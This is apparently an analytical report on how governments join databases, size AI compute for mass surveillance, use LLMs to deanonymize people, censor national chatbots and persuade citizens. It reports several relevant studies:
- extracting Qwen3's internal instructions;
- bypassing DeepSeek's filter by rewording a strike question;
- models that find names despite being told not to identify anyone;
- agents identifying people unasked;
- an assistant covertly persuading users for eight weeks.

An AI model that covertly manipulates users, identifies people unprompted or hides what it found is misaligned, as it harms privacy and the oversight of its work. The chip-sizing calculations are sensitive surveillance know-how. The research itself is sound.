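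Residents can read some of these logs in the Data Tracker on the state portal. It currently covers 22 databases, because joining is voluntary and the Information System Authority's *Data tracker* explains that each database owner has to build its own service to report usage. The justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, says the tracker has helped expose several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. In November 2026 the government approved a bill to extend it to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). *When Police Searches Stay Hidden* (Teige, 2026) reports that the same bill would let authorities temporarily hide lookups where disclosure could compromise criminal proceedings or national security.

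None of this stopped the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, from taking about 2,000 full bank statements when the law gave it access only to basic account information. Via Baltica's *Estonia* describes how the unit obtained them through the data exchange layer and the enforcement register, a channel between the state and the banks. The Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, who reviews whether officials respect the constitution, made this public in July 2025. Part of the cause was automatic access. When the register opened in January 2024, every agency that had used its predecessors was given access, and agencies then sent tens of thousands of bank queries in 14 months, according to ERR News' *Justice chancellor*.

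Pakosta suspended the unit's access that summer. It stayed suspended for more than a year, which the finance minister called disproportionate, until parliament set conditions in October 2026 for restoring it, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). That same month, the justice ministry also suspended access for the police and the Internal Security Service after they missed a 1 October deadline to connect to the Data Tracker. The tax board and bailiffs had met the deadline, Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026) reports. According to Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026), the security service wants its access back and argues that the duty to use the tracker does not cover its security work. If the service prevails, residents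 will be unable to see some of the most sensitive queries.

The unit had also wanted its own central database. According to a summary on Ground News, a 2025 bill, which critics called the "superdatabase" law, would have let it compile data from 11 national registers and run profile analyses and text and data mining on it. The data would have been anonymized, but analysts could have recovered the names when needed. The head of the Bar Association complained that the bill had no data protection impact assessment and ignored the EU's AI Act, the Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry reported. President Alar Karis refused to sign it, arguing that limits on transparency cannot depend solely on a state authority's own decision. When the unchanged bill returned to parliament, nobody voted for it and 70 members voted against it, according to ERR News' *Money laundering 'superdatabase' amendment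 fails to gain a single Riigikogu vote*.

A separate dispute concerned cameras that read number plates, of which there were more than 200, according to ERR News' *Interior minister*. ERR News' *Riigikogu rejects bill to legalize license plate recognition cameras* reports that the police had been using them without clear rules in law, and that the interior minister suspended them in mid-May 2025. The police defended the system as a tool for serious crimes and suicide alerts, and in ERR News' *Estonian police* they described recent cases in which it would have helped. Parliament rejected one bill to legalise the cameras but later passed another. Under the new rules, an officer who checks a plate in a criminal investigation must enter the case number, and the police may keep data for up to six weeks and must audit the system every year. ERR News' *PPA ready to reintroduce license plate recognition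 cameras* also quotes a police official admitting that cameras used to stay up after the reason for them had gone, because nobody reassessed it.

Estonia's high ranking is weak evidence on these disputes, which were about bank accounts and roads. Freedom House gives the country 5 points out of 6 on state surveillance, but that question covers internet activities. In *Estonia Stuck in Stagnation, Early Warning Signs of Democratic Backsliding Emerging* (2026), the Estonian Human Rights Centre lists the expansion of surveillance without legal safeguards among the warning signs, but judges that the country's democratic institutions still function. One weakness, as Kutti points out in *Right to respect for family and private life*, is that no one can impose a data protection fine on a public authority.

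Estonia's federated system with logs made misuse easier to trace but didn't prevent it. Outsiders with real powers acted on the misuse that came to light.

### Xinjiang, where joined data led to detention

The clearest documented harm from joined databases is in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims from 2017. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which a state-owned defence electronics company developed. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that officials used to send data to the platform and receive orders from it.

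The platform drew on data from checkpoints, cameras, phone and vehicle locations, identity cards, electricity meters and petrol stations. Officials added details by hand during home visits. The platform then flagged people for behaviour such as using a phone registered to someone else, using unusually large amounts of electricity or leaving their home area without permission. Its app sent each case to a local official, who questioned the person and might search their phone for any of 51 suspect network tools, including WhatsApp and VPNs.

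According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as part of the *China Cables*, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps, and placing another 706 in criminal detention.

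Those numbers also depended on the government's earlier decision to carry out mass detention, and on the camps and police it had for doing so. Without the joined data, officers would probably still have detained many people through informants and house searches. The joined data gave them a steady supply of names, including those of people flagged only for an unusual electricity bill. Much of this required little AI. For example, checking whether a phone's user is its registered owner takes only a simple database query. Assessors should therefore worry about joined databases run by police even before a country acquires advanced models.

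### Linking federal databases in the United States

The United States shows that a government can join databases without a data localization law. Federal agencies and the states already held the records. The main barrier to combining them was legal, especially the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits sharing between agencies, and stricter rules for tax records.

On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos". It told agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, and it sought "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so opponents sued over particular transfers. Courts reached mixed results in the first year:

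| Records | What courts decided |
|---|---|
| Social Security | A Maryland judge restricted access by staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June 2025 while the case went on. |
| Tax | One Washington judge let an agreement with immigration authorities stand in May 2025. Another halted the sharing of addresses in November, after the tax service had supplied about 47,000. |
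| Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes | A California judge blocked sharing with immigration authorities for 20 states in August 2025. In December he allowed basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not health records. |
| Food assistance | A California judge stopped the federal government in October 2025 from cutting funds to states that refused to hand over recipients' data. |

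Most of these rulings were preliminary, so anyone relying on them will need to check the current orders. Some of the lawsuits were filed before the executive order or challenge other decisions, and a ruling on one transfer does not settle whether the policy as a whole is lawful.

The Social Security case also shows why logs matter. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court, disclosing that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved. The agency could not establish exactly what they had put on it. One of the staff had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to analyse voter rolls. The judge who restricted access in 2025 did not have these facts.

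The harm here differs from Xinjiang's. Immigration officers wanted addresses to find people, and a person who had filed taxes or signed up for health care in good faith could become easier to deport. This may also discourage people from using those services, including legal residents who live with someone at risk of deportation.

### What to check

The first thing to check is who runs the joined databases. A police force or interior ministry that runs them can search them without asking anyone, and it has the strongest reasons to do so. A statistics office or digital agency is a better choice, provided the police cannot get administrator accounts there. The organisation chart may be misleading, so the list of administrators and their employers is worth checking here too.

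The rules should give a closed list of purposes and state which databases and types of query each one permits. A purpose such as "public interests" is too broad to limit anything. The rules should say separately whether officials may search by pattern, because a permission to look up named suspects can otherwise grow into a permission to screen everyone. It is also worth testing the rules on a routine case, such as a gun licence check. *Watchdog Warns Police Over Patient Records* (Teige, 2026) reports that Estonia's data protection authority formally warned the police in November 2026 over requests for medical information. An officer checking a gun licence had obtained an ambulance crew's notes, and the force's own review had missed it.

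A useful query log records each time someone views the data, with the official's name and a case number, and someone outside the agency reads it. Estonia has no uniform period for keeping such logs, according to a reply archived as *answer to request*, so the assessor needs to check the retention period for each database. The assessor should also ask for a random sample of queries and try to trace each one to a real case. According to Daily Baltic's *National Audit Office begins audit of FIU data requests* (2026), Estonia's National Audit Office is examining whether anyone can check the Financial Intelligence Unit's queries afterwards, and its report is due in the third quarter of 2027.

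The most important of these questions is probably who may add a new use, since the police can be using a join built for benefits a year later. Requiring a new law gives opponents time to object, as they did with Estonia's superdatabase, whereas a prime minister's decision or an agreement between two agencies may go unnoticed. The assessor should ask for a list of every connection and user group added in the past two years, with the legal basis for each, and look especially closely at access that agencies inherited from an older system.

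## Estimating how much surveillance the computing power allows

A government can search joined databases without a national computing cluster, but it needs AI chips to analyze material that someone would otherwise have to read, listen to or watch. In 2026, a country of 10 million adults would need a few hundred chips at most to have a model analyze their messages and phone calls, but tens of thousands to have a large model analyze video from a million cameras. A shortage of domestic compute can therefore limit video analysis, but it seldom limits text analysis.

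### Why surveillance seldom needs training

Few countries can afford to train a leading model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, and that only 32 countries have AI data centres. But a government does not need to train its own model to read its residents' messages, because it can run one that someone else has trained.

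Many of these are open-weight models, which the developer publishes for anyone to download. The government can run them on its own machines without the developer's knowledge. Open-weight models are also good enough for surveillance. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how well 15 model set-ups could identify people from anonymized interviews. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the best five, which all scored between 47.0% and 48.3%.

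An agency might still want to adapt a model to a regional language or local slang, but a narrow task may need little extra training. Wen and Li trained a small open-weight model on a few hundred interviews to mark passages that could reveal a speaker's identity. Before training, 20% of the text it marked matched the choices of a stronger model that had seen more evidence, and afterwards 77% did. Their goal was to help people redact documents, but an agency could adapt a model in much the same way.

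A government's assurance that its cluster is "for training" is worth little, since the same chips can run inference the next day.

Compute also seems to have mattered less than other factors in the surveillance systems that states already use. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six of them, from American number plate readers to the Xinjiang police platform. It examines computing requirements, but it blames authoritarian practices on centralized administrative data, gaps in regulation, officials who bypass human oversight, and the coding of group traits. The paper covers only six cases, reconstructed from public sources. Some of the systems predate capable language models, so the paper is better evidence about past surveillance than about what these models will add by reading text cheaply.

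### The chips one country would need

The number of chips for a task comes from a short formula:

chips needed = items per day × tokens per item ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 86,400)

A token is the unit in which a language model reads, about three-quarters of an English word, and a day has 86,400 seconds.

This estimate uses an invented country of 10 million adults who each produce 6,000 tokens of messages, posts and phone calls a day. The 6,000 figure is an assumption, equal to about half an hour of talk, and the result changes in proportion to it. The estimate also assumes that the government can already get the text in readable form.

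The country produces 60 billion tokens a day. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, reports that DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model, can read 22,476 tokens per second on each GB300, a recent NVIDIA chip. At that rate, one chip can read about 1.94 billion tokens in a day (22,476 × 86,400 seconds), so reading all 60 billion would take about 31 chips.

Those 31 chips would only read messages, but an agency would also want written output, such as a summary or a reason for flagging someone. When a later DeepSeek model wrote 1,000 tokens for every 2,000 it read, each chip produced 2,816 tokens of output per second. At that rate, the country would need about 123 chips. This estimate is high, because most messages don't need a summary half their length.

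Phone calls also have to be transcribed. NVIDIA lists a rate of 53,267 per second on eight chips for Whisper, a speech recognition model. Red Hat, a software company, explains that this test counts tokens. If all 6,000 tokens were speech, transcription would take about 104 more chips, for a total of roughly 230. The test uses clear recordings of people reading English books aloud, so transcripts of calls on bad phone lines or in less common languages would probably contain more errors.

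Older chips would also work. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) implies about 6,900 tokens per second on an H100, a chip from 2022, so reading alone would take about 100 H100s.

Cameras need far more compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay from March 2026, assumes 1,000 tokens per video frame. A million cameras at one frame per second produce 86.4 billion frames a day, and at DeepSeek-R1's reading speed the formula gives about 44,000 chips. DeepSeek-R1 handles only text, so this estimate needs checking against a model that handles images. In NVIDIA's results for a test on product photos, Qwen3-VL, a large open-weight model, processed about 18 items per second on each GB300. At that rate, the same cameras would need about 55,000 chips.

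An agency could save most of this computing power by checking each camera every ten seconds, or by using a simpler program. One such program, YOLO v11 M, finds objects such as people and cars but can't describe what is going on. NVIDIA lists its speed as 1,079 images per second on one chip, so about 930 chips could run it on all one million cameras. If the program then passed 5% of frames to the large model, the whole system would need about 3,700 chips.

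| Task in the invented country | Chips in 2026 | If efficiency improves tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Read all text, write nothing | 31 | 3 |
| Transcribe everything and write long summaries | 230 | 23 |
| Large model on a million cameras, one frame per second | 55,000 | 5,500 |
| The same, one frame every ten seconds | 5,500 | 550 |
| Object detector only, one frame per second | 930 | 93 |

These speeds come from engineers showing their systems at their best. A ministry that got half as much out of its chips would need twice as many. It could process text at night, when the machines are free, but live camera alerts require processing video as it arrives, so the ministry would also need spare capacity for busy hours.

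The number of tokens per chip could soon rise tenfold. LMSYS (2026) reports an increase of up to eight times on the same kind of hardware in under four months, partly from using less precise arithmetic. NVIDIA reports a gain of up to 2.7 times in six months on another system, from software alone. Both figures are best cases, and the gains won't necessarily multiply. Still, an assessor who finds a cluster too small for a given use should repeat the calculation every year.

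### How national clusters compare

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives chip counts for several national programmes. The table also includes the 2024 upgrade to France's Jean Zay. It counts every chip as being as fast as a GB300, so it overstates the computing power of clusters with older chips.

| Programme | Chips | Multiple of the 230 needed for text and speech | Cameras a large model could watch at one frame per second |
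|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay upgrade, France | about 1,500 | 7 | 27,000 |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | 18,000 | 78 | 330,000 |
| IndiaAI Mission | 34,381 | 149 | 620,000 |
| Stargate UAE, planned | 2.5 million | 11,000 | 45 million |

The multiples were calculated for the invented country and would differ for real populations. India has roughly a billion adults, so the most demanding version of the text task would take about 23,000 chips, or two-thirds of those in its programme. Only reading the text would take about 3,100.

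The chips counted also may not be at the government's disposal. India's are spread across 14 cloud companies, and the backers of the campus in the United Arab Emirates include OpenAI and Oracle. Researchers and companies will be using most of any cluster most of the time. But an agency would need only a small share to process text, and other users would notice little slowdown.

Electricity use differs in the same way. By Syed and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 256 H100s draws about 0.33 megawatts before cooling and would fit in an ordinary government building. At the same rate, 55,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts. A government would struggle to hide a power connection of that size, though it could say the data centre was for something else.

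### What models can infer from ordinary text

The low cost of having models read text matters because they can now identify who wrote it, as well as what it is about. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each user based on their posts. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), and when it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. These experiments cost less than $2,000 in total, and each attempt cost $1 to $4. At that price, investigating 10 million pseudonymous accounts would cost $10 million to $40 million.

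In another experiment, a system searched about 89,000 Hacker News users for the accounts matching 987 LinkedIn profiles. When tuned so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. Being in a larger pool of candidates protects people only a little. At 90% precision, the share of accounts found fell from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000, and the researchers roughly project 45% among a million.

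People who post more are easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues tried to match two sets of posts by the same Reddit users, using only their opinions of films. Again at 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A model might therefore easily identify an anonymous government critic who posts often, but not one who posted once.

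The researchers acknowledge that their results probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide. A dissident who changes details and keeps accounts separate would be harder to find, but researchers can't measure how much harder without unmasking real people.

Wen and Li avoided part of this problem by generating 822 artificial interviews based on the public details of real people. Without web search, three open-weight models identified 15–28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training, so disconnecting a government's machines from the internet would not fully prevent this use. Masking names and similar details helped little. In a sample of 143 interviews whose speakers had been identified by at least one system before masking, at least one system could still identify the speaker in 85.3% afterward. Everyone in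 the test had told their story publicly online, so these rates don't apply to a whole population.

The models also make a state's old anonymized datasets less safe to release or share. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) revisits a well-known case in which researchers identified Netflix customers from their film ratings. In the test with the least information per customer, AI agents identified 79.2% of customers, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. The agents also sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked.

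If a platform is domestic, the police can often just ask it who owns an account. Deanonymization helps them most when a foreign platform won't tell them, so it partly undoes the protection of keeping an account abroad. Mistakes are also a serious problem, because a wrong guess usually points to a real person. In Wen and Li's study, when the search results included the right name but the model chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

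### Whether owning the chips matters

A government might not need a national cluster, because it could rent the computing power. For text, this would be affordable. Dwarkesh Podcast's essay gives a price of 10 cents per million tokens for a good open-weight model, so reading the invented country's 60 billion tokens a day would cost about $2.2 million a year, or 22 cents per adult. Video would be much more expensive. At the same rate, checking a million cameras every ten seconds would cost about $315 million a year, and checking them every second about $3.2 billion. A national cluster could therefore make a real difference to a government's plans for video surveillance, especially if the government has already paid for the chips and some of them are idle.

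The usual answer is that a rented service comes with limits set by an outside party. For example, Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), written from inside OpenAI, describes an explicit understanding that the US Department of War will not use the company's models for domestic mass surveillance, including by analyzing commercially available data. An agency that runs its own model on its own chips does not need such an understanding.

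This answer is right about rented models, but an agency can avoid a model company's rules without owning a national cluster. It can rent bare chips and run an open-weight model on them, so that only the cloud company's terms apply. It can also buy 230 chips, about 29 of the usual eight-chip servers, unless export controls prevent the sale. Dwarkesh Podcast makes a version of this argument, predicting that by 2028 a government refused by a model company will run an open-weight model that is good enough to take notes on a camera feed. Wen and Li's results suggest that open-weight models were already good enough in 2026 to identify people from text.

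Outside limits are also only partly effective where they apply. Lermen and colleagues doubt that model companies can reliably detect deanonymization, because each step resembles ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking. When Wen and Li told their models not to identify anyone, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name while searching, which a supplier that checked only the final answers would miss.

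A national cluster probably adds little to a government's ability to analyse text, but a good deal to what it can do with video. It can also make surveillance less conspicuous. A ministry that rents or buys computing capacity has to pay for it, which may leave a contract or budget line that journalists can find. The same ministry may need only an account to use a cluster the state already owns.

### What the cluster's records would show

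An assessor can ask for three kinds of record, none of which is enough alone.

| Record | What an assessor could learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published list of allocations | Which bodies received chip time, how much, and for what stated purpose | Classified projects, vague titles such as "language technology", and time passed on to a partner |
| Job logs | Who ran which program, when and on how many chips | Usually the content of the data, and why someone wanted the result |
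| Rules on who may use the cluster | Whether police, intelligence agencies or their contractors are eligible, and who can grant exceptions | Use that breaks the rules, and machines outside the cluster |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, power and network use for billing. But these records don't cover machines that an agency keeps on its own premises, and nobody automatically adds up one customer's use across several providers.

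Most proposals for monitoring compute are designed to detect the training of very powerful models, which takes large numbers of chips for weeks. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, at least when users aren't trying to evade it. This software would not flag a surveillance system, because surveillance uses inference rather than training. Reporting thresholds set for large training runs would miss it too. The 230 chips in the invented country would provide about two million chip-hours a year, less than 1% of what a cluster the size of India's could supply.

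An assessor should therefore look at the pattern of use more than the amount. Research jobs tend to start and stop, while a system that reads a population's messages would run every day and take in a steady flow of new data. The cluster's network connections may therefore be more informative than its chip-hours. A permanent link from a telecoms company, a camera network or a police database to a "research" cluster needs an explanation. The assessor should ask for a list of all such links and a record of the interior ministry's own purchases of AI servers, since an agency that only wants to read text has little reason to use the national cluster.

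## Testing what a national model suppresses and promotes

A government can also use its chips to run a chatbot for its residents, which gives it influence over what they read. The best evidence that states censor AI models comes from China, where private companies build the leading models under state rules. Chatbots can change political opinions in experiments, but none published appears to have tested whether a government can use one to persuade its own citizens.

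### Where a government can intervene

A language model picks up facts and attitudes from its training text, so a government can shape a model by choosing that text. A government can also influence models it doesn't own, because state media publish large amounts of free text online and developers everywhere copy it into their training data.

After this first stage, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on sample answers, which a state can supply or approve. CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia, describes how researchers got Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to state its internal instructions. For questions about China, the model produced rules such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive", while for the United States, Kenya or Belgium the rules became "neutral and objective". The model wrote these rules itself, so they are a clue to its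 training and not a copy of a company document.

Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check a user's question or the model's reply. On Baidu's Ernie Bot, some questions bring up a message suggesting a new topic, and the earlier conversation then disappears. An operator can add a word to a filter within minutes of a protest, without retraining the model.

A regulator can also withhold permission to launch a model, and a government can make one model the default in schools, offices and phones, as Russia did with the Max messenger. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that the search engine Baidu and the social network Weibo have built DeepSeek, a Chinese model, into their services. People who use these services may get DeepSeek's answers without having chosen a chatbot.

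A government can do all of this without owning a model, but owning one may leave less of a paper trail. A state that wants a private company to censor usually has to issue a rule or an order, which may leak, whereas a ministry with its own model can tell its staff to do it.

### What Chinese and Vietnamese law requires

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) describe them in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 bans content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. In 2024, 238 services completed that filing.

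The agency also audits models after launch, focusing on how they answer politically sensitive questions. The agency says that during a campaign from April to July 2025, the company 360 improved how accurately its software blocks political and pornographic content.

Vietnam's rules are newer and vaguer. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026. JURIST's *Vietnam implements sweeping AI law* compares it to the EU's AI Act and reports that it sorts systems into risk tiers and bans those that pose systematic threats to national security or human dignity. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs a national database to register and monitor AI.

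Vietnam's Law on Data Security takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026), it prohibits using data, algorithms or AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security, public order or safety. The ban could stop a foreign disinformation campaign, but it could also cover a chatbot that accurately describes a land protest, if an official calls the description manipulation. Under the law, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and the National Data Center, will assess most systems that hold the two most sensitive classes of data.

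Another provision covers data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the text a model learns from. If poisoning directly threatens national security, the authorities may demand a correction within 72 hours or impose emergency measures. An official could try to use this power to remove critical articles by treating them as poisoning. No official has had the chance to do so yet, but Just Security cites earlier Freedom House research which found that rules in both Vietnam and China already required chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive topics.

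### Thailand's untested model

In early 2025, Thailand's science and technology development agency released Pathumma, a model meant to understand Thai context and culture. Thailand heavily censors criticism of its monarchy, and Just Security expects such restrictions to end up in AI systems whose developers yield to government pressure. That is a sensible prediction given Thai speech law, but no one appears to have published a test of how Pathumma answers questions about the king.

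A test of Pathumma would need to compare it with foreign models, because they also refuse some political requests about Thailand. Fortune (2026) reports on a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Researchers in Australia asked ten commercial models, most of them American, to write political criticism about ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including Thailand, and 14% of requests about five freer countries. So if Pathumma refused a third of requests about the restrictive countries, it would be about as restrictive as the average model in the study.

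### Refusals and omissions in Chinese models

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four from China and five from the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. For most models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations. The table gives results for questions in Chinese. An answer was "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested.

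| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0–3% | 6–10% |

A model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to get one wrong, so the two columns are best read together. In one wrong answer, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another Chinese model answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites.

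Pan and Xu checked whether something other than censorship could explain the gap. If Chinese training text were the whole cause, the Chinese models should have done much better in English, but switching language made far less difference than switching to an American model. If the Chinese models were simply weaker, they should also have done worse on 30 less sensitive questions about China, but the gap mostly closed on those. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested that was released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least often.

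This is good evidence of censorship, though the researchers caution that it can't prove the regulations caused the censorship. ChatGLM, for instance, originated at a university, which may explain its openness. Most of the models date from 2023, and the researchers tested them through a programming interface, so the figures may not match what people see in the apps.

In November 2025 the media research lab Gazzetta tested three chatbots on five situations that Chinese workers face, such as illegal overtime and organising delivery drivers. Gazzetta's account, *DeepSeek's double life*, describes DeepSeek starting to explain strike tactics, then deleting its answer and asking to change the subject. When the testers asked about "collective pressure actions" instead of strikes, it gave a detailed plan for sounding out colleagues, agreeing on demands, protecting the representatives and preparing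 for failure. The model could clearly produce this advice, so a filter seems to have been hiding it.

ChatGPT discussed independent unions freely but referred workers to a Chinese labour group that had shut down years earlier. Gemini explained the politics well but gave little practical help. The test used five scenarios and no scoring system, so it can't rank the three models. It does show that refusal rates are an incomplete measure, because a user skilled at working around the censorship could get more from the censored model than from the other two, while a factory worker who asked it plainly would get nothing. Gazzetta also warns that such workarounds probably leave a record of who was looking for what.

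### State media in everyone's training text

Foreign models also pick up a government's views from their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a search of a public collection of Chinese web text that developers use for training. The search found 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total, that shared long passages with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.

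To test how scripted Chinese news affects a model's answers, researchers used it to further train Llama 2, an open-weight American model. After training on only 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 articles answered that China was a democratic country.

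Commercial models show the same pattern. Nine research assistants compared pairs of unlabelled GPT-3.5 answers to questions about Chinese politics, with one answer prompted in Chinese and the other in English. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, against about 50% for questions on other subjects. A wider audit covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' local-language answers tended to favour its government relative to their English answers.

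Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated the audit on models from 2026 and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. This correlation is very strong, but it doesn't by itself show that state media are the cause. Of nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

Small languages are the most exposed to state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a large web collection and 6.8% of the Khmer pages. Most of these pages come from outlets whose content a government controls. The figure for Chinese is only 0.2%, far below Waight and colleagues' 1.64%, probably mainly because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites. Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere,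 and just 12% of their matches came from known government or news sites. The Uyghur and Khmer figures may therefore be too low as well.

The problem may be growing. Among English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent increase happened because independent public broadcasters blocked the programs that collect training text, while controlled outlets mostly left their pages open. Controlled and independent state media together still made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025.

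### The case for a national model

This evidence helps the case for national models. A Cambodian who uses an American chatbot in Khmer may already be getting a diluted version of their own government's views. Public developers who know the language can find better sources and are more likely to know which labour groups still exist. They can also keep a foreign state's views out of the model. According to CEIAS, Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported in 2026 that DeepSeek conceals key information about Estonian security and inserts Chinese propaganda.

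*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered Russian-language text by topic. They reasoned that Russian law punishes people for departing from the state's view on subjects such as LGBT rights, so the Russian web misrepresents what people think. Their argument is fair, and they published it along with their method.

But a censor can make the same argument. China Brief's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* quotes the claim that "there is no such thing as technology neutrality" from a 2023 article in the party newspaper People's Daily. Whether a filter removes propaganda or dissent depends on its list of topics and sources, so an assessor should ask for that list. Developers who refuse to publish it lose most of the benefit of this argument.

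### How far chatbots change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, usually for about nine minutes. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. In the first of the paper's three studies, people who talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift a month later.

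| What the researchers changed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Told the model to use facts and evidence | 10.6 points instead of 8.3 |
| Had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (small open-weight model) | about 9 points instead of 6 |
| Used a model trained with ten times the compute | about 1.6 points more |
| Tailored the model to the person | about 0.4 points more |

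With the second technique, a model small enough for a laptop was as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a government wouldn't need a big cluster to persuade people. If tailoring adds so little, the government would also gain little from joining databases. But the researchers tailored messages using people's stated views and basic facts such as age and party, and a police file might contain more useful information. Methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

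Chatbots also shifted voters' preferences during real election campaigns. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises experiments by David Rand and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which a chatbot argued for a candidate. In the American experiment, which had 2,306 participants, the chatbot moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points.

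Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Over 18,978 conversations in four experiments, AI beat every human group, including elite debaters by 4.6 points. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since it wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

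All these people were survey participants who had agreed to the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to daily life, giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

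The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign was limited mainly by a lack of opportunities to discuss basic income. The topic never came up for 40% of the people in that campaign, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the app.

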